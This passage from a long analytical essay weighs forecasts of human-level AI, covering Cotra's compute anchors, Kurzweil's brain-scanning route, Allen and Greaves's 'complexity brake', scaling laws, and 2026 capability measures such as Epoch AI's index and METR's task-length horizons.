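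Cotra said she spent the least time on this part of the forecast. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, where the easy gains may already have been made. By 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such rates instead of ranges. His *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* gives 2025 to 2040 as the most likely period.

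Alexander regards the corrected result as evidence for the method, but it is weak evidence because the analyst made the correction in 2025, when many people already expected AI around 2030. Alexander himself also reports that removing every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the answer.

### The anchors and the models of 2026

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. Epoch AI found 10,000-fold growth since 2020, which puts the largest training runs of 2026 at around 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. This is roughly consistent with the capacity of Colossus 2, which would perform about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in three months at 40% of its peak speed.

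The largest models have therefore used some 3,000 times the computation of a human lifetime, and about three times Cotra's adjusted figure. Her figures assume the methods of 2020, so they should be compared with effective compute. Tripling efficiency each year for six years gives a gain of about 700-fold, which makes the 2026 runs equivalent to about 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP with 2020 methods. This is 2,000 times the adjusted lifetime anchor, yet the world economy is growing far more slowly than 30% a year. Cotra seems to have been right to give that anchor little weight, unless the gains measured on language models overstate progress toward transformative AI or the economic effects are slow to appear.

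The next anchor, a brain-sized network with a short horizon, is about five times higher. At a growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, the largest runs would pass that anchor during 2027 and reach 10<sup>34</sup>, the level for the middle horizons, in 2030.

Cotra's H describes the feedback a system gets during training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Astral Codex Ten confuses the two when it considers the shortest horizons already ruled out because AI systems can do tasks that take people hours and have still not transformed the economy. Developers spent most of the early training compute on predicting the next word, where feedback is nearly immediate, and the resulting models were useful for much longer tasks. This is some evidence that short-horizon training achieves more than Cotra first assumed.

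At present growth rates, Kurzweil's remark about orders of magnitude applies better to training compute than to the computing power that $1,000 buys. The anchors range from 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>38</sup>, a span of seven orders of magnitude. Effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year would cross that range in about seven years. If budgets and training times stopped growing, it would take about eleven years with cheaper chips and better methods, or forty with cheaper chips alone.

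## Does the software of intelligence follow from enough hardware?

Cotra's anchors are estimates of the computation needed to train a human-level system, assuming somebody has a working training method. Kurzweil's dates depend on a similar assumption, his fifth premise, that the software will follow soon after the hardware is sufficient.

Critics object that a faster computer only runs the same programs faster. A chess program plays better when it can look further ahead, but more speed will not enable it to read. A chart of computing prices can show when people could afford to run a human-level program, but not when anyone will know how to write it. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil admits in his 1999 book that brute force is not enough without the right formulas.

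The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto* that problems grow along with processing power. Indexing the files on his laptop had once taken about an hour. Ten years later, on a far faster laptop, it took all night. Kurzweil answered in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that software had improved enormously for the money. In 1985, a $5,000 speech recognition program had a 1,000-word vocabulary, needed three hours of training and couldn't recognize continuous speech. By the time of his reply, a much better one cost $50. But better speech recognition also needed faster computers, so the example doesn't show how much of the progress came from software.

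### Kurzweil's route through the brain

Kurzweil's main answer to the objection is that the human brain is already a working example of the software. In the 2001 essay, he expects scanners to improve until they can record every neuron and connection. Researchers would start by scanning thin slices of frozen brains. By around 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would scan living brains from inside the capillaries. Neuroscientists would then work out what each region computes, and engineers would program more efficient versions and run them on circuits millions of times faster than neurons.

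Kurzweil's best example is Lloyd Watts's model of part of the human auditory system, which could locate and identify sounds in real time. Kurzweil writes that such models need about a thousand times less computation than the neurons they replace could theoretically perform. But hearing is a favorable case, because engineers understand sound and can check whether a program has located its source correctly. Nobody has a comparable description of what the brain regions involved in planning or reasoning take in and produce.

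Kurzweil (2000) also suggested that someone could copy a brain scan into a computer without understanding the whole brain, as long as they understood how its small parts behave. He thought a copy of his own brain made in 2035 would act like him.

According to Proulx (2007), the computer scientist Drew McDermott argued in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006) that Kurzweil offers no proof that the Singularity is coming, and that people could scan a brain into a computer and still not understand intelligence. Dettmers (2015), an AI researcher, argues similarly that a brain simulation can confirm that certain rules produce realistic activity, but doesn't reveal what the activity means, such as which pattern shows that a circuit has recognized an apple.

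This is a good objection to learning the brain's methods from a scan, although a simulation would help, because researchers could record every neuron in it and repeat any experiment. The objection doesn't apply to copying the brain, because an accurate copy would be intelligent whether or not anyone understood it. But copying requires far more exact data, since engineers can't fill gaps by knowing what a circuit is for.

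### How far brain scanning has come

Scientists have made progress in mapping nervous systems, mostly by cutting tissue into very thin slices and photographing each one with an electron microscope.

| Map | Year | Cells | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 neurons | about 7,000 |
| Fruit fly larva, whole brain | 2023 | 3,016 neurons | 548,000 |
| Adult fruit fly, whole brain | 2024 | 139,255 neurons | about 50 million |
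| Human cortex, one cubic millimeter | 2024 | 57,000 | 150 million |
| Mouse cortex, one cubic millimeter | 2025 | about 200,000 | 523 million |
| *Human brain, for comparison* | – | 86 billion neurons | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> |

From the worm to the adult fly, the largest complete map grew about 460-fold in 38 years, doubling every 4.3 years. At that pace, a map of the human brain would arrive around 2107. If the size doubled every year, the pace Kurzweil reported for brain databases, it would arrive around 2043. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, and most of the growth came after 2020, when machine learning had made it much easier to trace neurons through the images. The 2107 date may well be too late, but neither date is close to 2029.

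Kurzweil underestimated how much detail scanning a brain requires. In 2001 he thought a resolution of 200 nanometers was very close to what was needed. The researchers who mapped the human sample used pixels 4 nanometers wide and slices about 33 nanometers thick, which gives about 15,000 times as many data points for the same volume. Their raw images of one cubic millimeter took up 1.4 million billion bytes, roughly what Kurzweil expected from a scan of an entire brain.

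These methods also work only on dead tissue. The scanning robots don't exist, and nobody knows how to collect memories from a living brain, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes when discussing Kurzweil's hope of bringing back his father.

A wiring diagram also doesn't directly show how strongly each connection acts or how the brain's chemistry changes its behavior. Biologists had the worm's diagram for decades, yet in a review quoted in Vice's *Here's Your Ray Kurzweil Grain of Salt*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote that computational neuroscientists still couldn't understand the creature. Researchers have since done better with the fly. In 2024 one team built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and used machine learning to set the unknown connection strengths by training it to detect motion. The network correctly predicted the responses of many types of neuron.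 This is the reverse of what Kurzweil expected, which was that neuroscience would supply methods to AI.

### Allen and Greaves's objection

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) reconstructs their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

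1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. The software has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists won't understand the brain well enough by 2045.
4. Duplicating a brain also requires knowing how its parts behave, and that knowledge isn't growing exponentially.
5. AI researchers are far from building an equivalent from scratch, and their progress isn't growing exponentially either.

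Therefore human-level AI will not arrive by 2045.

Allen and Greaves support the third premise with what they call the "complexity brake". As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories, so each step gets harder. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that closer study of the brain keeps uncovering variation between neurons. Discoveries also come irregularly. According to the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they thought Kurzweil's schedule would "absolutely require" a massive acceleration in understanding every facet of the brain.

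They support the fourth premise with an analogy to birds, which appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer must also know how the parts work together.

The complexity brake is plausible, but a similar brake in chip making did not stop density from growing exponentially, because companies kept hiring more researchers. The neurologist Steven Novella had already pointed out in The NESS (2010) that rising difficulty can offset exponential progress. Whether it does depends on whether difficulty or progress grows faster, and Allen and Greaves measured neither. As AI Impacts comments, knowing that progress is slow and the goal is far away isn't enough to determine whether researchers will reach it by a particular date.

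### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied within days. In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he complained that Allen appeared not to have read Kurzweil's 2005 book, which was written partly to answer the charge that software was "stuck in the mud".

Allen and Greaves objected that the law of accelerating returns isn't a physical law. In the extracts collected in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), Kurzweil responds by comparing it to the laws of thermodynamics. He argues that the overall trend is predictable even though individual projects aren't, just as the behavior of a gas is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule.

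The comparison between research projects and molecules depends on very large numbers. When many independent random contributions add up, the typical error as a share of the total shrinks with the square root of their number. It is about one part in 100 billion for 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, but one part in ten for 100 research projects. Research projects also aren't independent, since researchers read one another's papers and tend to pursue the same ideas. The comparison may help explain a smooth trend in chip prices, which thousands of small improvements contribute to, but it gives much less reason to expect a few major AI discoveries to arrive on schedule.

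Kurzweil also denied that software stands still, citing an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. With the computers and methods of 1988, one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve. By 2003 it took about a minute, a speedup of 43 million. Faster computers contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms about 43,000. The speed of the algorithms therefore doubled about once a year, and that of the computers about every year and a half.

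This shows that software can sometimes improve exponentially. But Grötschel's field already had a slow method for solving the problem and an exact test of whether an answer was right. In 1988 nobody had a program that would have matched human intelligence, however long it ran. Exponential gains in efficiency are evidence about how quickly people improve a method they already have, but Allen and Greaves doubted that anyone would find a method for matching human intelligence.

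### What the genome shows about the brain's software

Kurzweil reads Allen as claiming that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique. He replies that this is impossible, because such a design would require hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome contains.

Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain* gives Kurzweil's calculation of how much code it would take to describe the brain. The genome's 3 billion base pairs carry 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes. Compression removes the repetition and leaves about 50 million bytes. About half of that describes the brain, and 25 million bytes is roughly a million lines of code.

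The first part of this argument is sound. A genome can't specify each of 100 trillion connections, so most of the wiring must come from repeated patterns and from experience. In his exchange with Lanier on Edge, Kurzweil explains that the genome specifies processes that begin with much randomness and then organize themselves as a person encounters the world.

The estimate of a million lines of code is more doubtful. A genome works inside a cell, where proteins fold and react according to chemistry that the genome doesn't have to encode. A programmer would have to write code for that chemistry too, or find a substitute for it. The biologist P. Z. Myers, whose article Gizmodo republished, argued that the genome is only the data and that the organism's development is the program. Kurzweil has answered that he never proposed to work out the brain's design from the genome, and Novella accepts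 this. But if scientists must study the brain itself, the size of the genome is little help in estimating how long that will take.

A short program can also be very hard to find. There are about 10<sup>60,000,000</sup> different files of 25 million bytes, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to ours.

Modern AI does support Kurzweil on one point. He wrote that experience adds greatly to the information in a brain, and that "the same can be said of AI systems". The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, written for teaching, needs only about 600 lines of code to define and train a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Training on text sets all 124 million of the model's adjustable values. But the 600 lines rely on software libraries with more than a million lines, much as a genome relies on the chemistry of the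 cell.

### Chalmers on hardware and other obstacles

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called software the biggest bottleneck to machine intelligence and hardware trends a poor basis for forecasting it. He thought no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

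Chalmers lists four ways to create machine intelligence: copying a brain, artificial evolution, machine learning and writing the program directly, which is the only one he doubts. This is a useful correction to both Kurzweil and Allen, because neither evolution nor machine learning requires much understanding of how the resulting system thinks.

He then asks what could prevent human-level machines from leading to far more intelligent ones. There may be structural obstacles, such as diminishing returns. In his example, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these gains never exceed about 21%, however many generations of machines follow. Improving one ability might also fail to improve others, as when better programming doesn't lead to better science. Or people and machines might be able to go further but not do so, because of a disaster, a shortage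 of resources or a decision to stop.

Cheaper hardware removes only part of one obstacle, a shortage of resources, because computing power is just one of the resources needed. Kurzweil is too certain when he writes that a computer that reaches human level "will necessarily soar past it" because machines are faster and can share what they learn. Chalmers notes that copying brains more accurately doesn't make them more intelligent, so anyone who built human-level AI that way would need another method to go beyond it. McDermott also thought it unrealistic that machines would augment their abilities without limit.

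### How cheap computing can help people find the software

The fifth premise has a better defense that doesn't require anyone to scan a brain. Cheap computing may make the software easier to find.

Moravec had argued this since the 1970s. In his 1998 article, he blamed AI's slow progress on a shortage of computing power. Computers got much cheaper from 1960 to 1990, but laboratories mostly bought more machines instead of more powerful ones. The typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second, which Moravec compared to the power of an insect's nervous system. Researchers were testing theories of human reasoning on hardware that couldn't have supported such reasoning even if the theories had been right.

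Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that during seventy years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge. In chess, many researchers had tried to program an understanding of the game, but Deep Blue won in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

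Sutton argues that researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed. Under that assumption, building knowledge into a program improves it fastest, but adding the knowledge is laborious, and the program stops improving when researchers have no more to add. Search and learning keep improving as computers get cheaper. He called the lesson bitter because researchers would rather have succeeded through their own insights.

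The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Image-recognition networks, for instance, work well partly because their designers built in the assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks is right, and Sutton chose all his examples with hindsight. Extra computing didn't rescue Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. So Sutton's lesson applies to methods that can use more computing, and people still have to find those methods.

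Cheap computing speeds up that search as well. Suppose one idea in 10,000 works, and a researcher needs a month of computing to test each one. The expected wait for an idea that works is more than 800 years. On a computer a thousand times as fast, each test takes about 45 minutes and the expected wait falls to ten months. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the researcher would run out of good ideas to test long before then. It would still be large in a field like machine learning, where researchers can't reliably predict from theory what will work.

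### What AI since 2012 has shown

Modern AI took off in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Both this type of network and its training method dated from the 1980s. The Toronto team trained theirs in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games. AlexNet is strong evidence for Moravec's case, because an old idea succeeded once there was enough hardware to run it.

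But the breakthrough also depended on data. The network learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs in ImageNet, a collection first released in 2009 that tens of thousands of online workers had helped sort. The team also used new techniques for training large networks and wrote efficient code for the graphics cards. Since affordable hardware and suitable data arrived at nearly the same time, we can't tell from the date of the breakthrough which one mattered more.

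Experts can misjudge how close software is. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg* reports that in the fall of 2014 the cognitive scientist Tomaso Poggio predicted that computers able to interpret images on their own were at least 20 years away. Google released a program that did so a month later. The program combined an image-recognition network with a type of network designed for translation, so both main parts already existed when Poggio made his prediction.

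Language models then went well beyond what Allen and Greaves thought AI could do without a theory of cognition. In 2011 they complained that the best medical programs contained detailed knowledge of the body but couldn't work out that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance. Today's chatbots answer such questions easily, write software and prove theorems, though their developers can't fully explain how. Training bypasses the complexity brake because engineers can learn how to improve a system's performance without understanding how the finished system thinks.

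The fifth premise, about building from scratch, therefore failed. The third and fourth may well have been correct. Scientists are still far from a detailed understanding of the brain, but progress in AI didn't require one. Allen and Greaves's conclusion about 2045 could still be true, but it would need another argument.

The same history counts against Kurzweil's preferred route. Brain research did influence AI, but mostly through findings from the 1940s to the 1960s, such as the discovery that cells early in the visual system respond to simple features like edges. Detailed brain scans contributed almost nothing. Nearly all language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that isn't copied from any known brain circuit. In 2011 Kurzweil conceded that much of AI had "progressed without significant insight" into how the brain performs similar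 functions.

Kurzweil deserves credit for another scenario in the 2001 essay, in which people could train large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language and then have them read "all of the world's literature". He expected computers to be reading with understanding by the 2010s. That approach is close to how developers built language models, and his date was only a few years early. But he called reverse-engineering the brain "the most compelling scenario", and he used progress in that work to argue that the software would be ready on time.

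The AI researcher Ben Goertzel also thought there was a way to build machine intelligence that could work sooner than fully copying the brain. In his 2007 reply to McDermott, which Proulx summarizes, he proposed putting virtual talking parrots into the online world Second Life, where they would learn language from thousands of human players. Developers ended up using text that people had already written instead of live conversation, but Goertzel was right that large numbers of ordinary people could supply the teaching.

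### Whether hardware sets the pace

Kurzweil's fifth premise is that adequate hardware is practically sufficient for machine intelligence, with the software following after a short delay. The record is against this. Supercomputers that matched Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power did not lead to human-level AI, and the systems that came closest to human abilities needed new designs, enormous amounts of text and growing numbers of people. The AlexNet paper had three authors, the GPT-3 paper had 31, and Google's first report on its Gemini models, in 2023, had more than 900.

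Hardware is necessary, but the amount needed depends on the software. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 would have needed nearly 9,000 years at full speed to train GPT-3, so no researcher of that time could have done it. Tianhe-1A, the fastest machine of 2010, would have needed under four years. If training methods tripled in efficiency every year from 2020 to 2026, as Epoch AI's estimate implies, then with the methods of 2026 the 1997 machine would need 12 years and Tianhe-1A about two days.

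The second figure is probably too low, because some of the improvements work well only in larger models, and both figures ignore memory limits. Still, by 2010 the main obstacles to a model like GPT-3 seem to have been that nobody knew how to build one and that the text still had to be collected.

Hardware still mattered after 2010, because researchers found those better methods largely by training networks and seeing what worked, and most of them couldn't have afforded the experiments at 2010 prices. Hardware can therefore limit how quickly software improves, even when machines are already fast enough to run the resulting software. In that case, cheaper computing would bring human-level AI closer, but the date would also depend on how many experiments people still had to run, which forecasters can't infer from a price curve.

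## How much capability more computing buys

Before developers train a large language model, they can estimate fairly well how accurately it will predict text, but they know much less about what it will be able to do. A forecast based on computing power has to estimate the model's prediction error and then, from that error, what useful work the model can do.

### From computing to prediction error

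A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how researchers turn these probabilities into a measure of error. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results over a test text. This average is the model's loss, or log-perplexity. A loss of 0.69 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of one half, and a loss of zero would mean perfect prediction.

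In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, found that loss fell smoothly as a power of the computation used in training. Researchers call such rules scaling laws. The exponent was about 0.05, so halving the loss would have taken 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times as much computation. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the recipe. The 2020 paper had recommended putting most of any extra computing into larger networks, but the DeepMind team found that the amount of training text should grow just as fast. They also added a floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly:

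loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/D<sup>0.28</sup>

N is the model's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The table starts with Chinchilla and increases N and D in equal proportion. "Avoidable loss" is the part of the loss above the floor of 1.69.

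| Training FLOP | Tokens | Avoidable loss | Total loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.4 trillion | 0.175 | 1.86 | 15.5% |
| 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 1.81 | 16.3% |
| 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 44 trillion | 0.088 | 1.78 | 16.9% |

Each tenfold increase in computing cuts the remaining avoidable loss by about 29%, so halving that loss takes a hundredfold increase. If computing grows exponentially, avoidable loss also shrinks exponentially, but much more slowly.

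Both papers have now been largely superseded. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the 2022 formula in 2024 and got different constants. Developers also stopped following the formula, because a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that developers now train leading models up to 100 times past the formula's recommended point.

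Newer scaling laws predict results on tasks in addition to loss. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested three that use results from cheaper models to forecast how often an expensive model will solve a problem within a given number of attempts. One uses training compute, another uses the numbers of parameters and tokens, and the third uses the probability the model assigns to a correct solution written by someone else. The constants keep changing, but every version has shown diminishing returns to computing.

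### Exponential computing and linear gains

The same pattern appears in older uses of computers. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared computing power with performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Since 1990, computing power in these fields had grown by between 38% and 145% a year. This growth accounted for at least half of the improvement in each field, although each additional unit of computing had only a tiny effect. Performance rose roughly in a straight line while computing power grew exponentially.

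The reason is easy to see in some of these fields. A chess program has to examine several times as many positions to look one move further ahead, so each extra move requires it to run several times as fast. A weather model that halves its grid spacing in all three dimensions has eight times as many cells. It usually has to halve its time step too, so doubling the detail takes 16 times as much work.

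Thompson, Ge and Manso count the changes in algorithms needed to use more computing as part of computing's contribution. Methods improved over the same years as hardware, so some of the gains may have come from ideas that would also have helped on older machines. This affects the share of the gains they attribute to computing more than the shape of the relationship between computing and capability.

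The philosopher David Thorstad draws on these results in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. He is arguing against Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. This part of his case runs roughly as follows:

1. For decades, hardware improved exponentially.
2. Over the same period, machines got better at tasks that call for intelligence at a roughly linear rate.
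3. So intelligence grows more slowly than in proportion to hardware.

Therefore exponential growth in hardware gives no reason to expect exponential growth in intelligence.

If he is right, a machine would gain only the same fixed amount of intelligence each time it doubled its own computing power. This is a serious problem for Kurzweil's account of what happens after machines reach human level. It is less of a problem for his predicted date for reaching that level, because intelligence that keeps rising in a straight line will still pass any given level.

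The usual reply is that intelligence has no natural unit, so whether it has grown "linearly" depends on the scale chosen. Chess ratings are an example. On the standard Elo scale, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, so ratings and odds carry the same information. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing adds 200 points. As computing grows exponentially, the rating then rises linearly, but the odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, because every 200 points multiplies them by the square root of ten, about 3.2.

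In this example the odds grow as the square root of computing, so Thorstad could still say the gain is less than proportional. But if computing grows exponentially, the odds do too, at half the rate. His conclusion also needs the second premise to hold for intelligence itself rather than for a rating. The reply also counts against Kurzweil, or anyone else who says machine intelligence has grown exponentially.

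Some findings don't depend on the scale. The date when a program first beats the world champion is the same whether one plots ratings or odds. A sudden change of slope also remains under any smooth change of scale, although with only a few noisy points it can be hard to tell from a gradual one. Some quantities, such as the cost of getting a job done, have units of their own, and Thorstad's argument would be stronger if he restated it in those units.

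### Two measures of AI's abilities

Measures of modern AI differ in shape for the same reason. Suppose a job consists of steps that must all succeed, and an AI system's chance of failing at each step halves every year.

| Year | Chance of failure per step | Steps in a job it completes half the time | Success on a 100-step job | Doublings in job length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 17 | 2% | 0 |
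| 1 | 2% | 34 | 13% | 1 |
| 2 | 1% | 69 | 37% | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 138 | 61% | 3 |
| 4 | 0.25% | 277 | 78% | 4 |
| 5 | 0.125% | 554 | 88% | 5 |

All three columns describe the same steady progress, though job length grows exponentially, success on the 100-step job follows an S-curve, and the number of doublings rises in a straight line.

Epoch AI's capabilities index behaves like the last column. It combines results from dozens of benchmarks by giving each AI model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. The gap between the two determines the expected score through a logistic curve. The index can therefore compare two models that have no benchmarks in common, provided that other models were tested on both sets. A fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, much as with chess ratings. Epoch AI set the arbitrary scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet,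 a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 150.

On this scale, Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, in a nearly straight line. Non-reasoning models, which answer without first writing out long chains of working, have gained about 6 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026. Another eight months at 14 points a year would have brought the record to about 168.

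The newest figures are higher than that. Anthropic computes its own version of the index and published the results in December. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, and an unreleased Anthropic model from November 186.3. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models as the public gets them, so the three-point gap between the released models means little. The two versions of the index differ too little to explain the higher scores, since OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's and 147 on Epoch AI's. Progress on the index has probably sped up in 2026.

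The size of the speedup depends on where one draws the trend lines. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted a trend of 29 points a year to recent Anthropic models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the lines and also got quite a good fit with a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.6 times the old one.

The blogger nostalgebraist objects, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the acceleration of 2024 was mainly OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, when it may have begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. If so, the industry record shows two companies making the same one-time improvement at different times, and anyone who expects a third acceleration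 on that basis is extrapolating from a coincidence of timing.

The choice of benchmarks also matters, because companies train their models on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Epoch AI found an acceleration in all but one of four measures. The exception was an index built from a test called WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, part of the faster progress on the other measures is specific to the settings developers train for.

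### Task length in hours

METR's best-known measure behaves like the column for job length. METR researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the time people needed. The measure is the task length, in human working time, at which the system's success rate is 50%. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

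METR first estimated that this task length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. A forum post on a later update, *METR Time Horizons*, reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. A year after Opus 4.5, the task length would be about 16 hours on the slower trend and 52 hours on the faster one.

Checking which is closer has become difficult. METR's original set had 170 tasks, few of which took people longer than a working day. When a system succeeds at nearly all of them, its result lies beyond the data and depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. Adding longer tasks means paying experts to spend days or weeks on each. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are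 getting harder to measure".

Hours are easier to understand than index points, but the figure doesn't measure how much work an AI system can take over. Half the attempts fail at that length, and METR put the length at which Opus 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time at only 27 minutes. The people METR times are also often new to the software involved. In one comparison, outside programmers took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The tasks also have results that a program can check, unlike much of what people do at work.

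The growth is still real. If every length were too long by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. But a logarithm turns an exponential into a straight line, so neither the exponential in hours nor the straight line in index points settles whether Thorstad is right.

### What prediction error leaves out

Loss measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and behave as a useful assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on this second stage at all. (Jared Kaplan, of the 2020 scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer.)

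His published figures allow a direct comparison of loss with ability. The two companies' loss values come from different texts and use different units, so they can be compared only within each company.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
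| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The scores of OpenAI's models rose 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan, quoted in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), concludes that a model's loss indicates the least it is likely to be able to do, not the most.

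That is a fair reading of the table, but within each company, the models with much lower loss are also much more capable. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to separate progress due to better prediction from progress due to other sources, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall, with a range of 35 to 75%. On that estimate, about half of recent progress came from something other than better prediction. The balance may be different at the leading companies, because they can spend more on both.

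Reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning also use computing, so more hardware can make a model more capable even when its pretraining loss stays the same. A scaling law for pretraining cannot predict the size of this gain. A forecaster in early 2024 who knew the pretraining loss of every future model would still have badly underestimated o3.

### Better methods, and whether they need more hardware

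Developers also learn to reach the same loss with less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI, MIT and Northeastern University, estimated from models released since 2012 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The common figure of threefold a year for algorithmic efficiency comes from this estimate. The paper also found that growth in computing had contributed more to progress than better methods.

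Forecasters multiply training compute by efficiency to get effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. The update of Cotra's model used 10.7-fold because it assumed slower growth in computing. Multiplying the two assumes that better methods help by the same factor at every scale, and so that efficiency would have improved at the same pace even if hardware had not.

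That assumption now looks doubtful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that earlier work implied for 2012 to 2023. They removed important innovations from small models to measure each one's contribution, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, with transformers, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

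A difference in exponents is enough to produce this effect. Suppose that avoidable loss falls as C<sup>−0.10</sup> with an old design and as C<sup>−0.15</sup> with a new one, where C is training compute, and that the two perform equally at C = 1. To match the new design at C = 100, the old one needs 100<sup>1.5</sup>, or 1,000, which is 10 times as much compute. To match it at C = 10,000, the old one needs 100 times as much. The measured gain in "algorithmic" efficiency rises because training compute increased, even though neither design changed.

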